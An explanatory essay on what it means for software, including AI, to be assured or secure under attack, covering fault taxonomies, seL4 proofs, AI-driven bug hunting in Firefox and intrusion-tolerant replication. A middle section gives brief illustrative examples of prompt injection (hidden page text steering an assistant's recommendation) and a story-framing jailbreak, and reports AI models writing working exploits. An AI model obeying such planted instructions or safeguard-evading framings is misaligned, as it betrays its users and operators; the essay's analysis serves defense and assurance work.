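# Assurance versus security: what it means for software, including AI, to be dependable under attack

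## What it means for software to be dependable, secure and assured

Software dependability is the branch of computer engineering that studies whether a system does its job well enough for people to rely on it. Computer security studies the same question when an adversary wants to read, alter or block what the system handles. Assurance means both justified confidence in a stated claim about a system and the work of justifying it, such as testing software or inspecting its design. Separate communities of engineers developed these subjects, and they sometimes use the same terms differently.

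When people call software secure or assured, they may mean that it contains no flaw an attacker could exploit, or that it will keep doing its job during an attack. Confusing these two claims causes harm. Engineers support them with different evidence, and a system can satisfy either one without the other.

### Faults, errors and failures

Much of the common vocabulary goes back to a committee that two professional groups for fault-tolerant computing set up in 1980. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues published the fullest statement of that vocabulary in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), where they tried to write down a minimum consensus between the dependability and security communities.

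A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user may be a person or another system. The system's function is what its makers intend it to do, and a specification describes that function. A failure is a departure from correct service that users can see. It can happen because the system does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not describe the function properly. Software can therefore pass every check against its specification and still fail, and people sometimes recognise the failure only from its consequences.

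A failure results from an error, which is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. The cause of an error is a fault. Suppose a programmer reserves memory for a hundred characters and forgets to check that the input fits. That omission is a fault, and it can stay dormant for years. When somebody types two hundred characters, the extra ones overwrite whatever the program stored next to it, and the corrupted data is an error. If the program never reads the damaged memory, or overwrites it before reading it, no failure occurs. If the program reads it and prints a wrong total, users see a failure.

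Many errors never cause a failure. According to Avizienis and colleagues, whether one does depends on the structure of the system, especially any spare or duplicate parts, and on whether the system ever needs the damaged part of its state. The chain from fault to error to failure also repeats at every scale, because the failure of one component is a fault in the larger system that contains it. A designer who cannot prevent a component from failing may still be able to keep that failure from reaching the user.

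A vulnerability is an internal fault that lets something from outside harm the system. An attack is a malicious fault that comes from outside. The missing length check is a vulnerability if an attacker can reach it, and the overlong input is the attack. Attacks can also be physical. One of the paper's examples is heating a computer's memory chips with a hairdryer until they produce errors that let the attacker get round the software's security.

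This usage is still current but not universal. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) applies the same three terms to programs that run on a blockchain. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that the terms lack consistent meanings across standards, and follows a 2017 international standard in which a fault is the manifestation of an error. That reverses the 2004 order, so a reader moving between the two literatures has to check which order each text uses.

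### Dependability and security

Avizienis and colleagues give two definitions of dependability. The original is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The other is the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. They added the second because systems usually fail at some point, and the first gives no way to decide whether a system that sometimes fails is still dependable.

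A system can meet the second definition without meeting the first. The second describes a property that the system has or lacks whether or not anyone knows it, while the first also requires grounds for trusting the system. Most of the difficulty with attacks lies in the difference between being able to withstand them and having grounds to believe so. For example, a server that has never been attacked might be able to withstand almost anything, but its owner has no justification for trusting it to do so.

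Somebody has to define "acceptable" with a number, or at least a stated limit. A dependability specification says how often and how badly the service may fail, for which classes of fault and in which environment. The specification for AAS, the planned replacement for the US air traffic control system, at first allowed a complete outage of three seconds a year. A new contract in 1994 relaxed this to five minutes a year. Avizienis and colleagues treat the three-second limit as a fault in the specification itself, because it was unjustifiably strict and raised the cost of development.

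Dependability covers several attributes: availability (the service is ready when users need it), reliability (it keeps working correctly), safety (it does not cause catastrophe), integrity (nothing alters the system improperly) and maintainability (people can repair and modify it). Security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure. For security, availability means availability for authorised actions, and an improper alteration is an unauthorised one.

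These attributes can conflict. For example, a system that shuts down at the first sign of tampering protects its secrets but becomes unavailable. The attributes are also matters of degree. Avizienis and colleagues hold that, because faults are unavoidable, no system is ever totally available, reliable, safe or secure. Survivability is a system's capability to fulfil its mission on time despite attacks, failures or accidents. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, describes it as a concept with much the same goal as dependability.

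### Four ways to get there

The 2004 taxonomy sorts the field's methods into four groups. Fault prevention keeps faults out of a system, for example by using programming languages that rule out certain mistakes. Fault removal finds and corrects those that get in anyway, through testing, code analysis or mathematical proof. Fault tolerance avoids service failures despite faults, usually by detecting an error and recovering from it. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how many will appear and what they are likely to do.

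Avizienis and colleagues group the four in two different ways, and the groupings cross:

| | Provides the ability to deliver trusted service | Provides confidence in that ability |
|---|---|---|
| Aims for a system free of faults | Fault prevention | Fault removal |
| Accepts that faults remain | Fault tolerance | Fault forecasting |

The rows correspond to the two claims. The claim that software has no exploitable flaw relies on prevention and removal. Tolerance doesn't support this claim because it leaves the flaw in place. All four methods can support the claim that the service will continue under attack, but that claim depends on tolerance and forecasting once prevention and removal have missed a flaw.

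Developers cannot find every fault, and correcting one may introduce another. The mechanisms for tolerating faults are also software, so their own faults need to be prevented and removed. Forecasting was also weak where attackers were involved. In 2004 the field generally regarded evaluating security against intentional faults as unfeasible or uninformative, because it had no widely accepted theory of probability for them.

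### What governments mean by software assurance

The United States officially defines software assurance as "the level of confidence that software functions as intended and is free of vulnerabilities", whether planted or accidental, throughout the software's life cycle. NIST, the federal standards institute, lists this definition from a 2015 glossary for national security systems. Congress had already put the same definition into law in January 2013, in a provision on software that the Department of Defense buys. It now appears in a note to the U.S. Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program*.

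The definition combines two claims. "Functions as intended" is about the service the software provides and does not mention attackers, while "free of vulnerabilities" is about what the software contains. *About Software Assurance*, from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), reproduces an older wording that has the same two parts but puts vulnerabilities first.

Taken literally, the second part is a very strong promise. Woody and Ellison (2017), in *Software Assurance Measurement*, write that software is never free of defects, and cite an American average of 0.75 defects per function point, a unit of software size. Not every defect is a vulnerability, but that average makes it hard to believe that a large program has none. The phrase "level of confidence" allows for some uncertainty. The 2013 law also allows for vulnerabilities, since it requires the department to rank those in its systems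 and choose remedies according to risk.

The Department of Defense's *Suggested Language to Incorporate* (2016), a working paper on contracts, shows more clearly how a buyer might check the promise. It ties "free of vulnerabilities" to two public catalogues, one of types of weakness and one of known vulnerabilities in particular products. The software qualifies if the entries most dangerous to the mission are absent and it runs with the least privilege its task requires. In a sample clause, the government lists the most important weaknesses and the contractor delivers software without them. If one is found later, the contractor's only liability is to repair it within an agreed number of days. This standard is much weaker than the wording of the definition, but it lets an outsider see what the analysts looked for and what they did not.

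The same paper also broadens "functions as intended". Testers must show that the intended functions are present, and must also use a catalogue of attack patterns to try to make the software do things it should not. On this reading, the first half of the definition already covers some behaviour under attack.

Other definitions of assurance cover different things. NATO's 2010 definition, which SEBoK's *System Assurance (glossary)* quotes from a guide for engineers, requires justified confidence that a system is free of "exploitable" vulnerabilities and refers to managing the risk from them. Woody and Mead (2017), in *Development and Transition of the SEI Software Assurance Curriculum*, describe a wider definition that they and their colleagues adopted for teaching. It adds security capabilities that suit the threat, and recovery from intrusions and failures, which assumes that some intrusions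 succeed. NIST also lists a NASA definition that does not mention vulnerabilities and describes assurance as a planned set of activities to make software conform to requirements, standards and procedures.

Definitions of the individual words also vary. The *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* (2010), from the US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), defines "assurance" as a measure of confidence that a system's security features enforce its security policy. The international standard ISO/IEC 15408, as worded in the *Software Assurance Glossary*, defines it as grounds for confidence that something meets its security objectives.

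*Software Security* (McGraw, 2004) defined its field as engineering software so that it "continues to function correctly under malicious attack". That definition is about service, but much of McGraw's advice is about removing flaws. For example, McGraw sees some value in filtering hostile traffic but thinks it is better to fix the broken code. This difference between the definition and much of the practice may be why it is so easy to confuse the claim that software will keep working under attack with the claim that its flaws have been removed.

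"Assurance" and "security" can each refer to either of two claims, so the claims need their own names. The no-vulnerability claim is that a system contains no flaw an attacker could exploit. The service-under-attack claim is that a system keeps delivering a stated function while attacked, even if some attacks succeed.

### A payment server, built twice

Suppose a server approves card payments for a chain of shops. Customers can attach a short note to a payment, but the code that reads the note does not check its length. An attacker discovers this and sends notes that are far too long.

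In the first version of the server, the designers ran the note-reading code as a separate process with no access to card numbers or balances. The overlong note crashes that process. A supervising program detects the crash and starts a new process, and meanwhile the customers' payments go through for the right amounts and in the usual time. The attack activated a fault and made one component fail, but the service did not fail. The service-under-attack claim is therefore true of this server, at least for this attack, even though the no-vulnerability claim is false.

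The second version has no such flaw. Suppose its programmers have proved that the code handles every request as the specification requires. The server can process 2,000 requests a second, and the shops normally send 1,000. An attacker adds 99,000 well-formed requests a second from computers all over the world. If the server picks requests at random, it processes 2 per cent of them, so only about 20 of the shops' 1,000 card payments go through each second, even though the code works as intended.

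So neither claim implies the other, though the 2004 taxonomy itself raises an objection. Avizienis and colleagues allow that weak or missing protection can be a vulnerability, and they compare an intrusion to a physical disturbance that gets in through lack of shielding. On that reading, the second server does have a vulnerability, because it has no defence against excess traffic. If every missing defence counts, the claim that a system has no vulnerabilities comes close to implying that attacks from outside will fail, because they would have nothing to exploit.

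The wide reading is coherent, but it makes the claim almost impossible to establish by examining the software. Whether 2,000 requests a second is enough depends on how much traffic an attacker can send, which analysts can't learn from the code. On the narrower reading, a vulnerability is a flaw in the software itself, so analysts at least know where to look. The first server has a vulnerability on either reading and keeps working, which settles the other direction.

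Because a service-under-attack claim covers only "a stated function", it covers confidentiality only if whoever makes it says so. Suppose the designers of the first server had let the note-reading process see card numbers. An attacker might then use the same flaw to copy the numbers while every payment cleared on time. Someone who had promised only that payments would continue would have kept that promise, despite the theft.

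### Trained models and written code

A programmer who writes a spam filter by hand writes rules, such as blocking any message from a listed address. If the filter blocks the wrong message, someone can find the rule responsible and change it. A developer who trains a model to filter spam collects many examples, and a training program adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's answers on those examples are good. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, contain billions of such numbers, and an engineer cannot read any of them as a rule and check it. There is often no full specification either, because developers tend to train models for tasks whose rules they cannot write down. The terms "error" and "failure" mean the same for a trained model as for other software, but the fault is harder to locate. It may lie in the examples, in the training method or in no single place, and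 the usual remedy is more training, which can also change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

Attackers have found ways to exploit a model even when the ordinary code around it has no flaws. One way is to use an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose, often very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. For example, changing the colours of a few pixels in a photograph of a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, could make an image classifier label it a toaster.

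In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a recipe from a web page. The page's owner has added white text on a white background telling any AI that reads it to recommend a certain brand of olive oil, and the assistant recommends the oil at the end of its summary.

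A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards exist to prevent, and the attacker is usually the user. For example, the operator of a detective game might instruct its chatbot never to reveal the murderer. If a player then asks for a bedtime story in which an owl explains how the case ended, and the chatbot names the murderer in the story, the jailbreak has worked.

The older vocabulary also applies to these cases, with some adjustment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to agents, which are language models joined to software that lets them call tools and carry out long tasks. The paper treats a fault as only a "candidate cause" of an error, which suits systems whose faults are hard to locate. Integrity includes ensuring that injected content gains no authority over what the agent does. The paper also separates two outcomes that a simple task-completion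 score would not distinguish. A malformed tool call that the agent then corrects is an error that need not become a failure, while an unauthorised disclosure is a safety failure even when the final answer is right.

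## The case for removing every vulnerability

An attack on software needs a flaw to exploit, unless it just swamps the system with traffic. If there is no flaw, it doesn't matter how skilled the attacker is or whether anybody foresaw the attack. A program is a finite text, so it has a limited number of flaws, and once its developers have removed one, no attacker can use it again.

Defenders have to deal with every flaw because an attacker may need only one. This can be a reason to remove every flaw just as well as a reason not to rely on removal, which is how people often use it. A developer who cuts the number of flaws from a hundred to ten has still left ten possible ways in.

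AI has made the argument more pressing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI model from Anthropic searched widely used software for unreported flaws. In OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. At that price, somebody will probably search for the obscure flaws that developers could once leave in place in the hope that nobody would spend months looking for them.

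Developers can try to remove every vulnerability either by proving that a program has no flaws of certain kinds or by searching for flaws and fixing them until none are left.

### The seL4 proof

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls which memory each program may use and when each program runs, so a flaw in the kernel can undo the protection of everything that runs on it. seL4 is a small kernel with about 10,000 lines of verified code. Engineers have used it for over a decade, including in an unmanned helicopter in HACMS, a US military research programme.

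The seL4 developers start from a specification in formal logic of what the kernel does. They then prove functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as the specification describes. A program checks each step of the proof.

Functional correctness means that the C code does what its specification allows and nothing else, so proving it rules out buffer overflows without anyone having to search for them. Suppose the specification allows a certain request to change one message buffer and no other memory. If the code could write past the end of that buffer, some input would make it change other memory too, and the proof would fail. Functional correctness also rules out memory leaks, arithmetic exceptions, uses of invalid pointers, and operations whose effect C leaves undefined.

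However, a compiler has to translate the C code into binary machine code before a processor can run it, and a faulty compiler could introduce a flaw that the C code does not have. For some types of processor, automated tools check that the binary does what the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

A kernel could match its specification and still be insecure if the specification let programs read each other's memory. The developers therefore prove that the specification itself preserves integrity, availability and confidentiality, which means an application cannot alter, block or read anything without authorisation. Since the binary implements the C code and the C code implements the specification, these properties also hold for the binary that the processor runs.

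These guarantees hold only if somebody sets the system up properly. If an engineer gives one application write access to another's memory, the integrity theorem does not protect the second application. For some configurations, the developers have also verified a program that reads a description of who may access what and sets the system up to match. Some of the guarantees are available only on certain processors.

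Nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the developers completed that proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the multicore version, and small ones in the unverified parts of verified versions. This contrast is better evidence for verification than the verified code's record alone, because both kinds of code come from the same project. If careful programming or a lack of scrutiny were the only explanation, the unverified code should have an equally good record.

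seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (in the ARM version) and 1,200 lines of boot code are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and the kernel manages its caches properly.
- No device other than the processor and its memory-management unit writes to memory directly, or any that does behaves itself. A misbehaving network card could overwrite the kernel, so drivers for such devices need verification of their own.
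- The developers have correctly worked out the conditions under which the kernel's own use of memory behaves normally. The proof checker does not force this part to be complete, and they say that human error is possible here.
- For confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information can leak. The developers know that this is false, because the proof does not cover timing: one program may be able to infer another's secret from how long an operation takes.

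The proof also assumes that the logic is consistent and the checker is correct, but the developers think these assumptions are much less likely to cause problems than the items above.

### Mozilla's search of Firefox

A web browser is far larger than seL4 and has no complete formal specification. Removing vulnerabilities from software like this means searching for them.

Early in 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in the browser Firefox. Over two weeks it scanned nearly 6,000 code files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which develops Firefox. Twenty-two of the flaws were vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla fixed all 22 in Firefox 148. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* reports that the model found kinds of logic error that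 fuzzing had missed. Fuzzing is an automated test that feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see whether it crashes.

Mozilla then built its own system, described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Engineers tell a model that a particular part of the code contains a bug and ask it to find the bug and build a test case. The model can run its tests, so it can discard suspected bugs that it fails to reproduce. Many copies work in parallel on different files. People then remove duplicates, judge severity, and write and review the fixes. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its releases that month, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

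The 423 flaws do not each give an attacker a way to take over a computer. Mozilla rates a flaw as high-severity based on how the program crashes, usually without checking whether an attacker could exploit it. Firefox also runs each website in a sandbox, a process with restricted access to the rest of the machine, so an attacker normally has to combine several flaws.

Mozilla still looks wise to assume that any such flaw might be exploitable. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the flaws it had found, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, on a test system without the sandbox. A month later, Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits.

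Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Attackers used to have the advantage because skilled people could find flaws that automated tools could not, and an attacker could spend months of expensive human effort finding just one. Mozilla has so far seen no category or complexity of flaw that people can find and the model can't, and no flaw from the model that an elite human researcher could not have found. It also doesn't expect future models to uncover wholly new forms of flaw, because people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about whether it is correct.

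The weak point in this argument is the step from categories of flaws to individual flaws. A searcher who can find every kind of flaw may still miss many examples of each kind. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, was careful on this point, saying that the techniques cover, "as far as we can tell, the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs" (quoted in Jacobs, *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*). In May Mozilla acknowledged that it had not found all the latent bugs in Firefox.

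### What later releases showed

If the number of flaws is finite and developers remove them faster than they add new ones, searches should eventually find fewer. Firefox's later releases provide a rough test of this.

Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that counts from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities are not a reliable measure of security on their own, partly because companies need not list flaws they discover themselves. Mozilla used to group the memory bugs its staff found under a single entry. By October 2026, when it published *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158*, it was listing each bug separately, which makes newer releases look worse. Braun and Kerschbaumer also report that many recent releases have included more security fixes.

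Two releases under the new method can be compared. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high-severity, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). Four weeks later, Firefox 161 fixed 110, according to IBTimes Australia's *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules* (2026), and Head Topics' *Firefox 161* puts the number of high-severity ones at 59. The total fell by about a third and the number of high-severity flaws by nearly half, but the number that could let an attacker escape the sandbox rose from 13 to 20.

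Two releases are too few to establish a trend. Mozilla was by then releasing a new version every two weeks, so the 110 fixes in Firefox 161 are still several times the monthly rate of 2025. Two releases of that size would make 220 fixes in four weeks, about half of April's total of 423, which counted individual bugs. The rate seems to have fallen from its peak but remained far from zero.

Even a long decline in the count would be hard to interpret, because the count depends on how hard people look and what tools they use. It can rise because a better model is searching, even as fewer flaws remain, or fall because the team is tired. The overlap between independent searches is a better guide to how many flaws exist. If two teams find 100 flaws each and 50 are the same, a simple estimate of the total is 100 × 100 / 50, or 200. If only five are the same, the estimate is 2,000. These estimates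 tend to be too low, because both teams find the easy flaws first. Counts of fixes do not show the overlap, but outsiders were clearly still finding flaws that Mozilla had not fixed. Of the 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159, OpenAI reported 41 and independent researchers reported 24.

One flaw in Firefox shows what a search for vulnerabilities can miss. The Hacker News' *Researchers Show a Single Malicious Webpage Visit Can Compromise Tor Browser* (2026) traces it to a change that Mozilla made for Firefox 147 in the component that turns frequently used JavaScript into machine code. An operation that could replace a block of memory was labelled as only reading memory, so the browser could go on using an address that was no longer valid. Visiting a malicious page was enough to trigger the flaw. It was in the JavaScript engine, which Anthropic had searched before the rest of Firefox, and it remained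 after the 271 fixes in Firefox 150 until Mozilla removed it in version 151.0.3. The security company Nebula combined it with a separate flaw in the Linux kernel to take control of an Android device.

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers for a while. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can see a fix before most users have installed it and work backwards to the flaw. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian report, describes how the research organisation Epoch AI tested this with GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, in 12 to 48 hours each and for about $1,000. Each attack could read any file on the victim's computer after a single visit to a web page. To escape the sandbox, the model rediscovered the same unpublished flaw every time. A similar attempt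 on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

Mozilla has responded by speeding up its release cycle, which Braun and Kerschbaumer connect with getting fixes to users sooner. Thomas, in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, reports that Mozilla also wants to stagger some fixes, so that hints about the sandbox and hints about the code inside it are not public at the same time. Mozilla also plans to have models examine each change as programmers submit it, to prevent new flaws.

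Developers can sometimes remove a whole class of flaw at once. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla made prototypes unchangeable by default in the privileged part of the browser instead of fixing each case. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI search, they saw that the models had repeatedly tried this method and failed. This is the most encouraging part of the Firefox evidence for anyone hoping to remove every vulnerability, because the change works without anyone having to find every example.

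### A bug just outside the proof

A proof avoids the problem of not knowing when to stop searching, but it covers only what somebody has proved. In April 2026 a researcher tested this on lean-zip, a program that compresses files in the widely used zlib format. Ten AI agents had written it in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, and had proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original.

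kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the test. The researcher deleted the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the testing would not know that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code.

It did find a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs use while they run. To store an array of bytes, the runtime reserves the size of the array plus 24 bytes. The largest number that fits in 64 bits is 2^64 − 1. If a file's size is falsely given as that number, adding 24 exceeds the limit and the result wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program writes past the end of them as it reads in the file. A file of 156 bytes was enough to trigger the bug,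 which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

The agent also found that a small file with a listed content size of several exabytes made lean-zip run out of memory and crash. The fault was in the part that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. The theorem about compressing and decompressing would not have helped, because it covers only files that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can write a file by hand.

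Carlini and colleagues report a similar case that involved no proof. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a program written in a memory-safe language, which normally prevents such flaws. The flaw was in one of the few places where the programmers had turned off the protection to work directly with the hardware.

People who favour proof can reply that both bugs in the Lean experiment were outside the verified code, as the theory predicts, and that the remedy is to verify more. The seL4 developers did this when they extended their proof from C code to the binary. Verification also seems to be getting easier, if AI agents can build and verify a program like lean-zip by themselves. I find this reply persuasive for the archive reader and much of the runtime, but verification cannot cover everything. The seL4 developers write that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and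 that people have to check those by other means.

### Security and the model of the attacker

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, distinguish three things that calling a system "secure" might mean: it withstands the attacks people actually carry out over some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks by someone with specified powers. A proof can support only the last of these, and only if the real attacker and the real machine match the model. Non-experts tend to think "secure" means that the system withstands all possible attacks. In February 2018 Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although seL4's own FAQ explained that the proofs don't guarantee this.

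The argument draws on earlier work by Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot. They distinguish proofs, which are deductive and concern a model, from claims that a deployed system is secure, which are inductive and depend on observing the world. In a row-hammer attack, for example, an attacker changes a memory cell by repeatedly accessing its neighbours. If the formal model assumes that only writing to a cell can change it, the attack succeeds even though the theorem remains true. Because no attack can refute a sound proof, the proof alone cannot establish that the machine is safe.

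Herley points out that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because the next attack might work. Some common security claims therefore cannot be falsified. Suppose an expert says that no website is secure unless its users change their passwords every 90 days. Refuting this would require showing that some website is secure without the rule, which no observation can do.

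A single exploit refutes the claim that a program has no vulnerabilities, but no observation can confirm it. If Mozilla removed the last flaw in Firefox, its engineers would see only that their searches had stopped finding flaws, which would also happen if the remaining flaws were too hard for their tools to find.

The best reply is that assurance requires justified confidence, not certainty, and a proof can provide much of that confidence by narrowing what is in doubt. Herley and van Oorschot themselves say that the value of a formal guarantee is that it "concentrates" doubt on the assumptions. An analyst attacking or defending seL4 can set aside thousands of lines of C and examine the short list of assumptions. That is a large gain, although the list is not always easy to read. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, reported that it took about a week's work to understand seL4's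 main theorem well enough to teach it. A search like Mozilla's gives no comparable list, so the confidence it provides has to come from the strength of the search and from what outsiders later find.

### What would count as a vulnerability in a trained model

The program that loads and runs an AI model is ordinary code, so developers can search it for vulnerabilities or prove properties of it as they would with any other program. These methods are harder to apply to the trained model.

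When a fuzzer finds fifty inputs that crash a browser, engineers may trace them all to one faulty line. Once they correct that line, none of the fifty inputs crashes the browser, and neither do countless others that nobody tried. The argument that flaws are finite depends on counting the faulty lines, which are few enough to remove, rather than the harmful inputs.

When an image classifier mistakes a slightly altered picture of a cat for a toaster, there is no faulty line of code to fix. The code that multiplies and adds the model's numbers may be correct. If each misleading input counts as a vulnerability, there may be far too many to remove one by one. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. If an attacker can raise or lower each value by one step or leave it alone, there are 3^150,528 possible versions of the picture, a number with more than 71,000 digits.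 Nobody could check them all individually, and retraining the model on some of them may change its answers to others.

One could instead look for the vulnerability in the model's weights. Mozilla was optimistic because people had designed Firefox so that they could reason about its correctness, and it warns that this argument weakens if AI-written code outgrows human understanding. A trained model's weights are already beyond human understanding. A proof would not solve this problem, because it needs a specification, which such a model often lacks.

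Some flaws are hard to separate from a system's function. A language model is useful because it follows instructions in text, and prompt injection exploits the same ability, which is one reason the vulnerability is hard to remove. If an engineer can't point to a faulty line of code, a faulty parameter or a specification that the model violates, it is unclear what a developer would have to remove before claiming that the model has no vulnerabilities.

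## The case for keeping a service running despite successful attacks

In 1997 Robert Ellison and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that no amount of hardening can make a system on an open network invulnerable. Nobody controls or can see the whole of such a network, so defenders cannot know who is connected or what they might try. Ellison's team advised organisations to identify their essential services and design their systems to keep those services running after an attacker has broken in.

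Mead, Ellison and colleagues (2000), in *Survivable Network Analysis Method*, turned this advice into a procedure for examining real systems. They stress that an organisation's mission has to survive the loss of any particular machine. Suppose a hurricane cuts the power across a region and a financial system shuts down for 12 hours. If its records stay intact and private, and it then resumes its essential services, it has fulfilled its mission. The same shutdown on an ordinary day would be a failure, even if the records stayed safe.

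Mead and colleagues look for four properties in a system. Resistance means keeping attackers out with passwords, access controls and encryption. Recognition means noticing an intrusion and working out what it has damaged. Recovery means restoring services, essential ones first, using backups and spare components. Adaptation means using what defenders learned from one intrusion to make the next less effective.

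Recovery has to work even if nobody finds the cause. If a bank's database contains wrong balances, the bank needs to restore the correct ones within minutes, but it may take weeks to learn whether a thief, a failing disk or a careless clerk was responsible. The main attraction of this approach is that defenders who can undo a kind of damage do not have to foresee every attack that could cause it.

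### How intrusion tolerance works

SRI International, a research institute, said in the outline of one of its projects that emphasis must move from unattainable "bulletproof" systems to intrusion-tolerant ones. Intrusion tolerance is fault tolerance in which the faults include break-ins. It usually relies on replication, which means running several copies of a program and acting only on results that enough of them agree on.

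Suppose a power company runs several replicas of the program that operates its circuit breakers. If every replica receives the same commands in the same order, a majority vote is enough to override replicas that an attacker controls. With three replicas, two correct ones outvote one compromised one. In general, 2f + 1 replicas can tolerate f compromised ones.

Agreeing on the order of commands is harder. Suppose two operators send "open" and "close" to the same breaker at almost the same moment. There are three replicas, A, B and C, and an attacker controls C. A receives "open" first and B receives "close" first. C reports to A that "open" arrived first and to B that "close" did. A and B cannot wait for all three votes, because a compromised replica may never answer, so each has to act on two. The two uncompromised replicas now have different records of whether the breaker is open.

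A fourth replica, D, solves the problem. Each replica now waits for three matching votes, and D, being honest, votes for only one order. If A, C and D vote to put "open" first, B can get only two votes for the other order, its own and C's, which is one too few.

The same reasoning applies to any group of n replicas, of which up to f may be compromised. Because those f may not respond, a replica can wait for only n − f votes. Any two groups of n − f replicas share at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members. Up to f of those shared members may be compromised, and at least one must not be, so n − 2f must be at least f + 1. Therefore n must be at least 3f + 1, which means that tolerating one compromised replica takes at least four replicas, tolerating two takes seven, and tolerating three takes ten.

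An attacker with enough time may eventually compromise more than f replicas. In *Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid*, Babay, Schultz and colleagues (2019) therefore take each replica down on a schedule and restore it from a clean copy. If up to k replicas may be recovering at once, the others can wait for only n − f − k votes, and by the same calculation the system needs 3f + 2k + 1 replicas. Tolerating one compromised replica while another recovers therefore requires six replicas.

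None of this helps if the replicas are identical, because an attacker who can break into one can break into them all. Pal, Loyall and colleagues point out in *Making Real-time Systems Survive Malicious Attacks* that simultaneous failures in a redundant system may be unlikely when they are accidental, but may become close to certain soon after someone discovers a vulnerability that the replicas share. Babay and colleagues use a compiler that randomizes each replica's layout in memory. The program behaves as before, but an exploit that relies on one layout is very unlikely to work on another. Each recovery also installs a new variant, so an attacker has to start again.

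Even perfect diversity helps only if each replica is fairly hard to break into. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of compromising any one replica, independently of the others. The chance of compromising at least two out of four, which defeats the system, is about 5 per cent, or half the risk of running a single server. If the chance for each replica is 50 per cent, the attacker defeats the four-replica system 69 per cent of the time, so a single server would be safer. Four replicas are safer than one only when the chance for each is below about 23 per cent. Replication can also make secrets easier to steal, because an attacker who can read one complete copy does not need the others.

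### DPASA and its numerical requirements

*Effective Monitoring of a Survivable Distributed Networked Information System* (Rubel, Atighetchi and colleagues, 2008) describes a challenge that DARPA, the US military's research agency, set in 2002. Researchers were to take an existing information system and show that it could survive unconstrained attack by a red team (experts hired to attack it) with the skills of a nation state.

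The resulting project, DPASA, employed about 25 people for two and a half years and cost $11 million. Its subject was a system through which military programs publish information, subscribe to it and search it. Sanders (2007), in *Probabilistic Validation of Computer System Security*, lists the requirements, which included the following:

- The system must provide 100 per cent of its critical functionality under sustained attack by a top-level red team that has had three months to plan.
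- It must keep 95 per cent of attacks from achieving their objectives for 12 hours.
- It must detect 95 per cent of large-scale attacks within 10 minutes and 99 per cent within four hours, with a false alarm rate below 1 per cent.

The first requirement is almost purely a claim about service under attack. It sets no limit on how many machines the attackers may take over, as long as the critical functions continue. The second is harder to interpret, because a percentage of attacks depends on which attacks people count, and here the attackers choose which attacks to make.

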